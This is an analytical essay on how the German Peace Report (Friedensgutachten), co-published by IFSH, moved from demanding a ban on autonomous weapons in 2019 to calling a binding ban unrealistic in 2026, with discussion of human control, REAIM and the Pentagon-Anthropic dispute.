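# IFSH and the German Peace Report (Friedensgutachten) on autonomous weapons and military AI

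## What is the Friedensgutachten, and what part does IFSH play in it?

The Friedensgutachten (Peace Report) is a yearbook in which four German peace research institutes analyse current wars and security problems and advise German policymakers on how to respond. It has appeared every year since 1987. One of the four publishers is the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy at the University of Hamburg (IFSH, after its German name). The others are the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF, or HSFK in older editions, after its German name), the Bonn International Centre for Conflict Studies (bicc), and the Institute for Development and Peace (INEF) at the University of Duisburg-Essen.

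Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, are one of many subjects in the yearbook. In 2019 the institutes asked Germany to work for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In 2026 they called a legally binding ban unrealistic and made no recommendation on these weapons. How much of either position can be attributed to IFSH depends on how the institutes write the yearbook.

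They write it for the federal parliament (the Bundestag) and the federal government, as the University of Bayreuth (2025) noted about that year's edition. The editors present each new volume in June at the Federal Press Conference in Berlin and then to ministries and parliamentary groups, according to their press release *The 2026 Peace Report Warns of a World of Warlords* (2026). The web page IFSH's *Peace Report* lists the printed book at 15 euros and offers the digital version free. The full text exists only in German, according to Saalfeld's *Power Politics Drives Global Conflicts* (2026), though the editors' opening statement is also published in English.

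### From signed essays to joint chapters

Krell, Bahr and von Schubert (1987) edited the first volume, *Friedensgutachten 1987*, which HSFK published in Frankfurt. Egon Bahr was the Social Democratic politician who had negotiated much of West Germany's détente with the Eastern bloc. IFSH published the 1989 volume, according to the library record for *Friedensgutachten* (1987), before the commercial publisher LIT took over the series in 1990. The current publisher is transcript, in Bielefeld. The group of institutes has also changed. The title page of *Friedensgutachten 2002*, edited by Schoch and Hauswedell (2002) and others, listed five institutes, the fifth being FEST, a Protestant research institute.

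As late as 2017, the *Friedensgutachten* contained articles under their authors' own names. Fürtig (2017), for instance, is the sole author of pages 95 to 108. He came from the German Institute for Global and Area Studies, which is not among the report's publishers.

The institutes dropped that format in 2018. According to their press release on idw, a German news service for science, the new design has five standing chapters, on armed conflicts, sustainable peace, arms dynamics, institutional peacekeeping and transnational security risks. An additional chapter, "Fokus", examines one current conflict in more depth. Teams from political science, sociology, ethnology, physics and regional studies now wrote the chapters together. *Bewaffnete Konflikte* (von Boemcken, Meininghaus and colleagues, 2018), the first chapter on armed conflicts in the new format, has seven authors.

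These newer rules cover everything the institutes have published on autonomous weapons in the yearbook since 2019. Under the old rules, the yearbook might have carried an essay on the subject by a single IFSH author.

### How an edition is built

*Frieden retten!*, the 2025 Friedensgutachten, follows the usual pattern. It opens with the editors' joint statement, in German and then in English. Next come the focus chapter, which that year covers the destruction of political order under President Trump, and the five standing chapters, which cover the war in Sudan, minimum standards of international law, European rearmament, the state of the world order and refugee policy. The fifth chapter is now titled "societal peace" instead of "transnational security risks". The statement and every chapter begin with numbered recommendations, before any argument for them, so an official with five minutes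 can read only the recommendations.

The same six people signed the Friedensgutachten's joint statement in 2025 and its successor, *The new warlords* (2026). Three work at PRIF: Nicole Deitelhoff, Christopher Daase and Claudia Baumgart-Ochse, who has run the yearbook's editorial office since 2017. The other institutes have one signatory each: Conrad Schetter for bicc, Tobias Debiel for INEF and Ursula Schröder for IFSH. According to PRIF's *About the Peace Report*, the editors base the statement on the analyses in the researchers' chapters, summarising and assessing the results and formulating recommendations.

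A recommendation's prominence therefore depends on where it appears in the volume. The arms chapter of 2026 begins with eight recommendations. The second is a call for European strength in artificial intelligence (AI) and for "digital sovereignty", meaning less dependence on American and Chinese technology. It appears again as the eighth of ten recommendations in the editors' statement. The call for a moratorium on stationing new land-based intermediate-range missiles is in the chapter's list but not in the statement's. Both are official advice from the four institutes, but journalists at the press conference are more likely to have seen the one on AI.

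The Friedensgutachten covers autonomous weapons and military AI mainly in its chapter "Rüstungsdynamiken" (arms dynamics), alongside many other topics. *Rüstungskontrolle schärfen* (2019), that year's chapter, opens with arms exports, the condition of arms control treaties, and world military spending, which was 1,600 billion euros in 2018, almost a fifth above its Cold War peak. The 2025 section headings included NATO, the European arms market, intermediate-range missiles, the strategic arms race, chemical weapons and cyberspace. The 2026 chapter was entirely about new technologies, but it covered biotechnology, missile defence, nuclear treaties and weapons in space as well as autonomous systems.

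### Who answers for a chapter

Each chapter ends with a list of authors and their institutes, with the word "Koordination" after the name of the person who leads the team. Daase of PRIF coordinated the Friedensgutachten's 2026 arms chapter, *Risiken und Chancen neuer Technologien*, leading eleven authors, eight from PRIF and three from IFSH. The institutes share the coordinating work. INEF, for example, led the chapter on sustainable peace in the same edition, as Saalfeld mentions.

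Individual passages in the Friedensgutachten are unsigned, including the two parts of the 2026 chapter that deal with autonomous systems and the eight recommendations. One can often guess correctly from the authors' specialities who drafted what, but colleagues from another institute may have rewritten or cut parts of the draft. The recommendations therefore belong jointly to the four institutes, and writing that "IFSH demanded" something in them would be wrong or, at best, incomplete. The author lists show only which IFSH researchers worked on a given chapter and whether one of them led the team.

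Joint authorship can hide differences between the institutes behind careful wording, though the editors sometimes print them. The clearest recent example concerns arms exports. In its 2025 coalition agreement, the new German government announced that export policy would also take economic interests into account, and that weapons should "in principle" not go to countries that use them for internal repression or in breach of international law. All six editors thought this wording left room for interpretation, but they wrote in the 2025 statement that they had a "Dissens" (disagreement) over what Germany should do instead.

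Some of them wanted a return to restrictive rules that put human rights and the protection of civilians first. They saw no convincing economic reason to sell arms outside the European Union and NATO, since orders from the German armed forces and their allies would keep the industry busy for years. The rest considered European cooperation on armaments more urgent and accepted that Germany might have to loosen its export rules to get it, as long as it still weighed humanitarian concerns against foreign policy, security and economic ones. The central practical problem is that countries that build a tank together have to agree on who may buy it, and a partner with strict rules can block the others' sales.

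The editors did not reveal who took which side, so readers cannot infer IFSH's own view even from this open disagreement. The dispute did affect the advice, since none of the statement's nine recommendations deals with arms exports in general. The only one on the subject asks for a ban on exporting to Israel weapons that could be used in Gaza or the West Bank, which all six supported. A missing recommendation can therefore result from a disagreement, although readers know this here only because the editors disclosed it. Where the editors note no disagreement, the text has to count as the position of all four institutes.

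### IFSH

IFSH has studied the conditions of peace and security since 1971 and had more than 70 staff in 2025. Schröder, a professor of political science at the University of Hamburg, has been its research director since 2017. She studies how peace and security orders in Europe and beyond arise and change. The institute has a liaison officer from the German armed forces permanently on its team, and its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, presents him as a link to defence policy in practice.

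The research area "arms control and new technologies", led by Ulrich Kühn, is the part of the institute most relevant to autonomous weapons. Its social and natural scientists study weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons, disruptive technologies and cyberspace. In 2025 they worked mostly on nuclear and conventional deterrence and less on autonomous weapons, while the cybersecurity researchers turned increasingly to deepfakes, realistic media produced or altered with AI. Of the institute's 23 doctoral projects that year, one is directly about regulating autonomous weapons, a study of the international arms control debate that Anja Dahlmann began in 2020. Another, by Johanna Polle, covers the Bundestag's debates on military drones between 2009 and 2019.

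Dahlmann also heads IFSH's Berlin office, though IFSH marks her post as paused in 2025. The institute opened the office in 2019 to be nearer to parliament and the ministries. Its staff follow parliamentary business and hold closed briefings for officials and experts. After the 2025 election, they invited new members of the Bundestag and their staff to short breakfast talks on the nuclear order, the defence of the Baltic region and active cyber defence.

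The German Foreign Office funds the research project that the office's core team of three belongs to, as well as the institute's cybersecurity research. Such funding is fairly ordinary in German policy research and does not prove influence in either direction. But the Friedensgutachten advises the government that the ministry is part of, and three of the eleven people who wrote the 2026 arms chapter work in the research area the ministry helps fund.

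### The terms of the debate

*Präventive Regulierung autonomer Waffensysteme* (Dahlmann and Dickow 2019), a study for the Berlin think tank Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik, defines autonomous weapon systems as weapons that can select and engage a target without human intervention. United Nations documents usually call them "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS. Autonomy in this sense doesn't require free will or general intelligence, so a fairly simple machine can qualify.

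A small drone with an explosive charge can be remotely piloted or autonomous. With a remotely piloted drone, a person chooses the target. The pilot watches the picture from the drone's camera, decides that a certain vehicle is an enemy tank, and steers the drone into it. In Ukraine some pilots steer through a fibre-optic cable that the drone trails behind it, because an enemy can jam a radio link, but the 2026 arms chapter notes that this reduces range and flexibility. With an autonomous drone, soldiers launch it towards an area with the instruction to attack radar stations, the software on board finds one, and the drone dives at it. Nobody has looked at that particular radar and decided to destroy it. Manufacturers are working on such options because jamming cannot stop them.

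Flying without a pilot does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. Most of the autonomy in use so far concerns navigation, route planning and the coordination of swarms. Software that helps search for targets does not make a weapon autonomous either. Some systems can recognise camouflage nets and point the operator to a possible target, but the operator decides whether to attack.

The argument about human control begins with that middle case. The term, often given as "meaningful human control", refers to the demand that people keep real judgement over the use of force. An operator who has two seconds to confirm a suggestion on a screen, and no other information, has formally consented, but few advocates of human control would be satisfied. They want the operator to understand the situation and to have the time and the means to refuse. Much of the disagreement between governments is about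 how much of this a rule should require, and at which stage of an attack.

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 United Nations treaty whose protocols restrict or prohibit weapons such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A ban on autonomous weapons could become another protocol. But the member states decide by consensus, so one government can hold up a text that all the others want.

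The remaining difficulty is dual use, which means that the same technology can serve civilian and military purposes. Delivery robots and industrial machines need sensors, motion planning and object recognition, and the 2026 team observes that armed forces can use almost identical components in military vehicles. Software that directs traffic can, without basic technical changes, help to identify targets or plan supplies. Dual use complicates preventive arms control, which tries to limit a weapon while engineers are still developing it and before armies have bought it in large numbers, because much of the development takes place in civilian firms for civilian customers. It also complicates verification, which means checking whether states keep to an agreement. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell from the outside of a drone whether its software will wait for an operator's decision,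 and an update may quickly change whether it does.

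## What did the report say about autonomous weapons from 2019 to 2025?

The arms chapter of the 2019 Friedensgutachten contains ten recommendations. In the fifth, the institutes demanded that Germany work for a ban on autonomous weapons. They justified this in one sentence, saying that nobody may leave the decision over life and death to a machine. In the same recommendation, they asked the German government to strengthen existing controls on the spread of drones.

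Margret Johannsen of IFSH coordinated the chapter. Six of its ten authors worked at IFSH: Johannsen, Christian Alwardt, Michael Brzoska, Götz Neuneck, Johanna Polle and Wolfgang Zellner. Three others came from HSFK and one from bicc. INEF had no author on the team, but the demand is still joint advice from all four institutes.

In the chapter's conclusions, the team added that it wanted a ban on autonomous weapons under international law. It did not define the weapons that a ban would cover, name a forum in which Germany should pursue it, or propose steps as specific as those it recommended for drones. On drones, it said Germany should oppose any move to take armed drones out of the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement, two agreements under which states restrict exports of missiles, weapons and related technology. It also said governments should disclose the size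 of their drone fleets and accept checks on whether they use drones lawfully.

### Acting before the weapon exists

The chapter gives its reasoning about new weapons in a short passage on preventive arms control, which aims to stop an arms race before it starts. The first step is to assess how a new technology would affect peace and security. States can then use the assessment to agree to ban whatever they find destabilising.

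The Friedensgutachten lists five criteria for this assessment, all of which also apply in older forms of arms control:

- crisis stability, or whether the weapon would push governments to strike early when tension is high
- the risk of an arms race, in which each side buys more because the other does
- the risk of proliferation to further states and to armed groups
- the potential for harm, including harm that international humanitarian law forbids
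- the scope for verification

A weapon can do well on one of these and badly on another. Satellites can easily count large missiles in fixed silos, for example, but because the missiles cannot move, an enemy may be tempted to destroy them first.

The method only works if governments agree early that a technology is dangerous, and the team explained why they often don't. Countries that lead in a technology hesitate to regulate it as long as they see an advantage for themselves. It is also hard to foresee how armies will use an invention, since that depends on who develops it and for what purpose. And civilian research, the main source of new technology, moves so fast that there is usually little time before somebody builds a military version. A government that waits until it is certain of the danger will probably act too late.

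### AI, autonomous weapons and drones

The team applied this reasoning to three technologies, beginning with AI in general. Almost all industrial states and the EU had drawn up civilian AI strategies in 2017 or 2018, and practically all wanted to lead the world in at least part of the field. Vladimir Putin had said that whoever mastered AI would master the world. Many armed forces saw opportunities in AI. The team saw a danger that people would find it harder to tell how a result had come about, and that faster processes could make a crisis escalate.

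Lethal autonomous weapons were the most difficult case. The team expected them to be highly complex systems, built mostly from civilian technology, with software and AI as the essential parts. States had not agreed on what such a weapon is or how it differs from others. The United States, China and Russia had different interests and expectations. The Geneva talks had not made satisfactory progress, and in 2019 they were to continue with less meeting time and lower hopes. The delegations had mostly discussed whether the weapons could comply with humanitarian law, and had given little prominence to their effect on stability between states, which is central to preventive arms control.

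The 2019 Friedensgutachten judged that the chance had largely been lost for remotely piloted military drones. Drones were spreading worldwide and steadily improving, partly thanks to civilian research. They could lower the threshold for using force and make killings outside the law easier, and outsiders could hack them. Islamic State had already armed civilian models. Most Western states refrained from exporting powerful drones under voluntary agreements, but the United States had loosened its rules to compete with China, which sold cheaper drones with fewer conditions.

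The chapter applies the five criteria only occasionally in these cases. Crisis stability comes up in the passage on AI, and proliferation in the one on drones. The passage on autonomous weapons is mainly about the obstacles to an agreement and does not mention verification, the hardest problem for a weapon whose autonomy depends on software. The chapter argues for assessing autonomous weapons early but does not assess them.

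### A ban against the odds

The team concluded that preventive arms control was difficult for modern technologies because some states were critical of regulation in all three fields and a large share of the research was civilian. It saw the most important task as making governments aware of the destabilising effects as early as possible. This is a much more modest aim than the ban demanded in the same chapter, and a sceptical official could fairly have questioned that demand.

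The ban rests on a moral reason, while the five criteria concern consequences. If a machine may never decide over life and death, it doesn't matter whether it is accurate, sets off an arms race or can be found by inspectors. A weapon could in principle pass all five criteria and still be morally unacceptable. The moral reason also doesn't depend on the outcome of an assessment that nobody had yet made. But it does little to persuade governments that expect a military advantage. They are more likely to listen to an argument about their own security, which the Geneva delegations had neglected, for instance that a rival's weapons would react just as fast as theirs.

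Great-power opposition is a weaker objection to a ban than it seems. The tables in the 2019 Friedensgutachten list two bans that states concluded without these powers: the 1997 convention on anti-personnel mines, which the United States, Russia and China have not joined, and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions. Verification problems have not always prevented a treaty either, since the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had 182 full members but no organisation to check their compliance. Germany could have pursued a ban on autonomous weapons in the same way, starting with willing states. The team did not discuss this route for autonomous weapons, though it thought efforts outside the United Nations were more promising for small arms.

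The missing definition is the more serious gap. Governments knew what a landmine was when they banned it, but a ban on autonomous weapons would have to separate a forbidden function from permitted ones, often within the same drone. The team had reported that states could not agree where to draw that line. Working for a ban was still a defensible aim for German diplomacy, but the plan was incomplete because it skipped the shared view of the danger and the shared idea of the weapon that the chapter described as coming first.

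### A paragraph in 2020

The Friedensgutachten's 2020 arms chapter, *Zwischen Cyberfrieden und Cyberkrieg*, is mainly about cyberspace. None of its ten recommendations concerns autonomous weapons. These weapons come up in one paragraph on unmanned weapons, in a survey of arms control that also covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, ammunition and space.

According to that paragraph, armed forces were still buying and automating unmanned weapons. Germany had decided in 2018 to lease Heron TP drones, which can carry weapons, and was helping to develop a European combat drone, without a broad public debate or a basic political decision on arming them. The discussion about whether autonomous weapons violate international law and therefore need regulation was stuck ("festgefahren"), and the experts who met in Geneva in 2019 had again failed to reach a breakthrough. The delegations had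 agreed only to keep talking in 2020 and 2021 and to draw up a common framework for later negotiations.

The 2020 report neither repeated nor withdrew the demand for a ban. For cyberspace, it recommended that Germany work in the United Nations for a norm against cyberattacks on critical civilian infrastructure, and limit its own counter-attacks to exceptional cases with the Bundestag's consent. Such rules restrict how states use a technology without banning the technology itself. This suits software, which is hard to define as a weapon and harder to count, and the institutes later took a similar approach to military AI.

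### Minimum standards in 2024

The 2021 arms chapter was titled "Keine Rüstungskooperation ohne europäische Rüstungsexportkontrollen" (no arms cooperation without European arms export controls), according to the source list in the Friedensgutachten's *Welt ohne Kompass* (2024). *Welt ohne Kompass* gave a full section to the war in Ukraine and described the battlefield as a test bed. Both armies there used drones in great numbers and AI to find targets, and the institutes had no large war of this kind to observe in 2019. Seven of the chapter's eleven authors came from IFSH and four from PRIF, including Brzoska and PRIF's Niklas Schörnig, who had also been on the 2019 team. Anja Dahlmann of IFSH, who had co-written the 2019 study *Präventive Regulierung autonomer Waffensysteme*, coordinated the chapter.

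The war in Ukraine had changed military drones. The typical armed drones of the 2000s and early 2010s, such as the American Reaper, were large, slow aircraft that cost millions of dollars and that working air defences could shoot down. The most important drones in Ukraine often cost less than 1,000 dollars, weighed under 25 kilograms and flew about ten kilometres. Soldiers used them to direct artillery and drop grenades, or steered them into targets as ammunition. The two sides used tens of thousands of them in 2023, and Ukraine planned to buy more than a million in 2024.

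The drone section of the 2024 Friedensgutachten also gives jamming as a reason armies want more autonomy. Loitering munitions circle over an area, look for targets and attack, either with a person's approval or on their own. They are less vulnerable to jamming than piloted drones. The 2019 chapter had explained the pressure towards autonomous weapons less concretely, attributing it mostly to the general pace of civilian research.

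Armed forces had meanwhile begun using AI to analyse data and select targets, which the earlier demand hardly addressed. Ukraine used MetaConstellation to analyse Russian troop movements, identify combatants and plan operations. According to reports the team cited, the Israeli armed forces used the systems The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza to automatically select thousands of possible targets, both people and buildings. A ban on autonomous weapons would still allow such software as long as a person orders each strike. But the team considered the human role "mindestens fraglich" (questionable at the very least) when machines analyse and evaluate so much of the data and the war speeds up as a result.

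It also questioned whether complete bans were still realistic in AI, given the pace of development and the advantages that armed forces at least believed they would gain. One of its examples was the Pentagon's 2023 Replicator programme, which was meant to supply several thousand cheap, highly autonomous small drones within 18 to 24 months to deter China.

This doubt is milder than the institutes' judgement of 2026. It concerns complete bans in the field of AI, and a government could share it and still want to outlaw weapons that choose human targets by themselves. The team did not draw that distinction, however, and its nine recommendations do not include the 2019 demand. In the eighth, the team instead recommends that states overcome the deadlock over regulating military AI and agree on common standards for the role of people in warfare and for the safety of the systems. It adds that Germany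 could provide forums and resources.

The new advice improved on the old in two ways. Standards for the human role would also apply to targeting software, which by 2024 was a pressing problem in its own right. The team also proposed developing new norms in forums outside the United Nations, since international bodies could hardly produce them at the time. But the advice was vague on content. The 2024 Friedensgutachten does not specify how much an operator would have to know, or how long they would need to examine a target, before a decision counted as human. In their joint statement, the editors called international rules urgently necessary but politically unlikely for now, and none of the statement's eight recommendations is about military AI.

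The argument that faster decisions could make future crises more dangerous appears almost unchanged in both chapters. The evidence from Ukraine supports it only in part, showing that armies already at war can find and hit targets sooner. It doesn't show whether AI would push two governments into a war they did not want, so the team was right to present this as a risk for the future.

### Other priorities in 2025

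The arms chapter of the 2025 Friedensgutachten contains no passage on autonomous weapons, and none of its ten recommendations deals with them or with rules for military AI. IFSH's influence on the chapter was strongest in these years, at least by number of authors. Tobias Fella of IFSH coordinated the 2025 chapter, and eight of its ten authors came from IFSH and two from PRIF.

AI appears only in connection with other subjects. The German government had listed it among the key technologies to be procured nationally. AI made complex cyberattacks easier for beginners, and according to Ukrainian reports it had helped Russian intelligence services double the tempo of their cyber operations within two years. The team also mentioned disinformation produced with AI.

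In 2019 the institutes wanted to stop armed drones from spreading. In 2025 Fella's team considered how Europe might defend the Baltic states without American help. One option was to hold territory behind a belt of fortifications instead of relying on fast counter-attacks. European NATO members would then need far more artillery and a massive increase in tactical drones, which they could supply fairly quickly together with Ukraine. The two positions are compatible, since a country can buy drones and still restrict their export. But a government that needs large numbers of drones and expects the enemy to jam them has a stronger interest in autonomy than Germany had in 2019.

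The omission is only weak evidence that the institutes had changed their minds about autonomous weapons. Donald Trump's return to office had put the American security guarantee for Europe in doubt, and the chapter was largely about the consequences. The omission may also reflect who wrote the chapter, since neither Dahlmann nor Schörnig was on the team. Even arms control had become less clearly desirable. The team warned that Washington and Moscow might make agreements at Europe's expense, and that European states might in an extreme case have to consider how to block them.

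The same volume's chapter on sustainable peace has a section on outlawing categories of weapons, which covers anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and explosive weapons in populated areas, but not autonomous weapons. The Friedensgutachten reports that Russia was using anti-personnel mines in Ukraine more extensively than anyone else in the world. The United States had supplied such mines to Ukraine in November 2024, although Ukraine belongs to the treaty that bans them. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states were turning away from such bans. In 2019 the mine treaty could still serve as a model for banning a weapon without the great powers, but by 2025 states that had accepted the ban were giving it up because Russia threatened them.

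## What does the 2026 report say about military AI and autonomous weapons?

The 2026 arms chapter, "Risiken und Chancen neuer Technologien" (risks and opportunities of new technologies), covered autonomous weapons again after a gap in 2025. Christopher Daase's team wrote that a legally binding ban "bleibt auch 2026 unrealistisch" (remains unrealistic in 2026 as well). The team's IFSH members were Timur Kadyshev, Mateusz Łabuz and Matthias Schulze, a much smaller share of the authors than in 2025.

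### Why AI escapes existing controls

The 2026 Friedensgutachten first discusses AI in general. Machine learning and large language models have turned AI from a set of specialised tools into a general one, useful in administration, industry and war. Most of it is software, which is easy to copy and share and often freely available. Customs officers cannot stop a file that thousands of people have already downloaded the way they can stop a crate of missile engines at a port. The report concludes that governments would have to control abstract functions instead of products, which it considers hardly practicable because the supply chains run through many countries and it is difficult to establish who is responsible for what.

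This argument is convincing for export controls but less so for prohibitions. The same chapter describes the Biological Weapons Convention, which restricts biological agents and equipment by purpose rather than by a list of forbidden products. It allows them only for protective, preventive or other peaceful ends, so a laboratory may keep a dangerous pathogen to develop a vaccine but not to make a weapon. States can therefore outlaw a use of a technology without outlawing the technology itself. Verifying compliance is much harder, and the team reports that, for political reasons, the convention's members could not even discuss verification for two decades.

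A few countries and companies control most of the chips, computing power and critical raw materials needed to build advanced AI, while the software is far less concentrated. The team worries that European firms such as ASML, which makes machines for chip factories, could lose their independence, caught between the United States and China. It does not consider whether governments could use control over these resources for arms control. That would probably do little to limit small autonomous drones, since recognising a radar station takes much less computing power than running a large language model.

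### A drone that loses its data link

The 2026 Friedensgutachten says that autonomy in weapons is still mostly limited to navigation and swarming. It says armed forces could have handed the decision to attack over to machines years ago, and that jamming now gives manufacturers a reason to prepare for that step.

The chapter's example is the HX-2, a strike drone from the German company Helsing. Helsing (2024) presented it as having a range of up to 100 kilometres and said that a single operator could control a swarm. The Friedensgutachten notes that Helsing advertises the drone's ability to engage targets without a continuous data link.

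That phrase can describe two very different weapons. One drone loses its link during the final approach, after an operator has picked out a tank on the screen. Its software keeps the camera on the tank, and the drone completes an attack that a person ordered. The other drone loses its link ten minutes earlier, keeps searching, finds a vehicle that nobody has seen, classifies it as a tank and dives. Only the second drone is an autonomous weapon in the sense of the Geneva debate.

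Published accounts differ on how much the HX-2 can do without its operator. Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK* describes software that follows a target in the last phase of flight even if the link fails. It adds that Helsing could technically let the AI decide to attack as well, but leaves that decision to people for ethical reasons and because Western armed forces demand it. The defence publisher Janes concluded from the company's information that a drone cut off from its operator could still search for, identify and engage targets. Helsing promised "full human control and oversight", which the 2026 chapter does not mention, but its announcement does not explain how an operator controls a drone after losing contact with it. These accounts are good evidence that the capability is close, but not that Helsing sells a weapon that chooses its own targets.

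### Has the debate on human control worked?

The team thinks the limited use of such options shows that the international debate since 2014 on autonomous weapons and human control has had an effect. But several other causes could have produced this restraint, and the chapter doesn't examine them.

Unreliable technology is the most obvious explanation for the apparent restraint. Engineers can build a fully autonomous weapon, but a commander may not want it flying near his own troops. An officer who expects the software to confuse a tractor with a tank will keep a human operator, whatever diplomats say in Geneva. Armies have also had simpler ways than autonomy to counter jamming, such as the fibre-optic cables that the chapter mentions. Outsiders can rarely tell whether an operator approved a particular strike, so armies may be showing less restraint than it appears.

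Armed forces that hold back because the machines make mistakes will stop holding back when the machines improve, whereas at least some of those that hold back on principle will refuse even a system that works. The HX-2 offers some support for the team's view, since according to Calibre Defence its maker could make it more autonomous but chooses not to. But a company that sells to European governments has good reason to describe itself this way, and its customers may want a person in the loop as much to prevent accidents as for moral reasons. The debate has probably influenced what Western armies order and what manufacturers promise them, but "shows" is too strong a word for this evidence, and the example doesn't concern Russia or China.

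### Hegseth against Anthropic

The team expects the restraint could erode, either in a military emergency or because some states are willing to use fully autonomous systems. It illustrates this with a dispute between Pentagon head Pete Hegseth and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. The Friedensgutachten discusses the dispute in one sentence and takes it as evidence that normative objections from science, politics or business have only a limited effect against power interests.

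Anthropic had been supplying Claude to the US military for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Its contracts had never included mass surveillance within the United States or fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted its suppliers to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic's chief executive refused in February 2026, saying that new contract language had made "virtually no progress" on either point, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026). Hegseth then declared Anthropic a risk to the national security supply chain. Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

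The chapter's description of this as a normative objection is only partly right. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) rejected mass surveillance as incompatible with democratic values. His main objection to fully autonomous weapons, however, was that current AI is "simply not reliable enough". He also said that proper oversight and guardrails were lacking, but he thought such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and had offered to help the Pentagon make the systems more reliable. That offer is incompatible with the belief that a machine must never decide over life and death. The case therefore supports unreliable technology as an explanation at least as well as it supports norms, and an objection based on unreliability no longer applies once the technology is good enough.

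Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the designation earlier in the company's lawsuit. In August, after the institutes had published their chapter, she found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under another law by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously Hegseth's argument that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. Anthropic was also concerned about reliability, because it feared that a weapon would attack the wrong people. The company petitioned the court again in October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it likely that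 the full court would rehear the case.

These events partly support the team's pessimism. Anthropic estimated that the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News, and the Pentagon quickly had another supplier. But the dispute was about the terms on which a company sells software, and it does not show that the American armed forces gave up any of their own restraints on using weapons.

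### An unrealistic ban and voluntary rules

The Friedensgutachten bases its verdict on the CCW talks in Geneva, where it says disputes over definitions and vetoes by technologically leading states have blocked all progress. It notes that the 2019 guiding principles are not binding and that the draft text under negotiation contains no ban. It still credits the talks with drawing attention to the issue, and mentions a 2024 resolution in which the UN General Assembly stressed the growing risks of lethal autonomous weapons.

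This forecast is hard to dispute for a forum that decides by consensus. It applies less clearly to a treaty among willing states, which the team does not discuss. The editors' joint statement in the Friedensgutachten, *Die neuen Warlords. Gewaltdynamiken einhegen* (2026), recommends strengthening the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, as a way around blocked institutions, on the grounds that the Security Council will not serve peace policy in the foreseeable future. Neither the editors nor the chapter's team applies this idea to autonomous weapons.

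The chapter focuses instead on voluntary rules. Since 2023, governments have met at conferences on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), where industry and civil society have a larger role than in the UN talks. At the second conference, in Seoul in 2024, 61 states supported a "Blueprint for Action" that calls for human control and reliable systems. These commitments are politically binding, so a state that breaks them may lose credibility, but no court or inspector can enforce them.

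The United States wrote a similar text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Signatories should keep military AI within a responsible human chain of command, minimise unintended bias and accidents, and take precautions throughout a system's life, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The 2026 chapter wrongly dates the declaration to 2024. The United States launched it in The Hague in February 2023, and 47 states had endorsed it by that November, as Vergun reported for the Pentagon's news service in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. In March 2024 the endorsing states, by then 54, held their first plenary meeting and planned three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary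 Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The mistake does not damage the chapter's argument, but the correct date shows that the American text came out before the Blueprint.

In 2025, a commission attached to the REAIM process added the principle of "responsibility by design", which holds that developers should build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the start instead of leaving them to the soldiers who use it. For a strike drone, this could mean software that will not release the weapon without an operator's confirmation and that records who gave it. The principle suits a technology that governments can hardly regulate as a product. Its weakness is that developers can later rewrite the software, for instance when jamming makes confirmation impossible.

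The team sees this as a "growing normative consensus" that makes at least shared guardrails for military AI possible. But by the time it finished the chapter, the number of states endorsing such texts had fallen. The chapter does not mention the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, two months before the latest access dates in the chapter's bibliography. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 states that endorsed the summit's "Pathways to Action", compared with more than 60 for the Blueprint and more than 50 for the first summit's document. Neither the United States nor China endorsed it, although at least one of them had supported each earlier text. A later list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names, including Germany and Ukraine.

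The drop in signatures may not reflect a change in what governments think about military AI. Several delegates blamed tense relations between Washington and its European allies for making some countries hesitate, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). But voluntary rules depend entirely on states' willingness to join, so a bad political climate is still a serious problem for them. The team leaves open whether the guardrails would survive if some states ignored them and used fully autonomous weapons, and the outcome in A Coruña is a stronger reason for doubt than any the team printed.

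### Eight recommendations

The 2026 Friedensgutachten advises Germany to:

1. promote civilian research on security and defence and protect it better against espionage, without forbidding universities to commit themselves to civilian research or forcing them to work with the armed forces
2. strengthen European AI and reduce dependence on the United States and China
3. rely less on American interceptor missiles, through joint European production
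4. seek a moratorium on stationing new land-based intermediate-range missiles
5. support chemical disarmament in Syria and independent investigations of suspected Russian chemical attacks in Ukraine
6. strengthen the control of biological weapons and examine uses of AI in verifying it
7. raise the proliferation risks of more highly enriched uranium for new types of reactor
8. promote international acceptance of AI in verification, perhaps starting with a workshop

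None of these concerns autonomous weapons or limits on military AI. The second is mainly about industry. In it, the team recommends that Europe expand its research and secure access to raw materials and computing power, but attaches no conditions about military use. Since the team also argues that civilian AI needs no basic technical change to serve an army, this amounts to advice to build military capacity too. There may be a case for that on grounds of control, though the team does not make this connection. A country that buys its AI abroad depends on rules that others make, and the Anthropic dispute shows how hard a government may press a supplier to change them.

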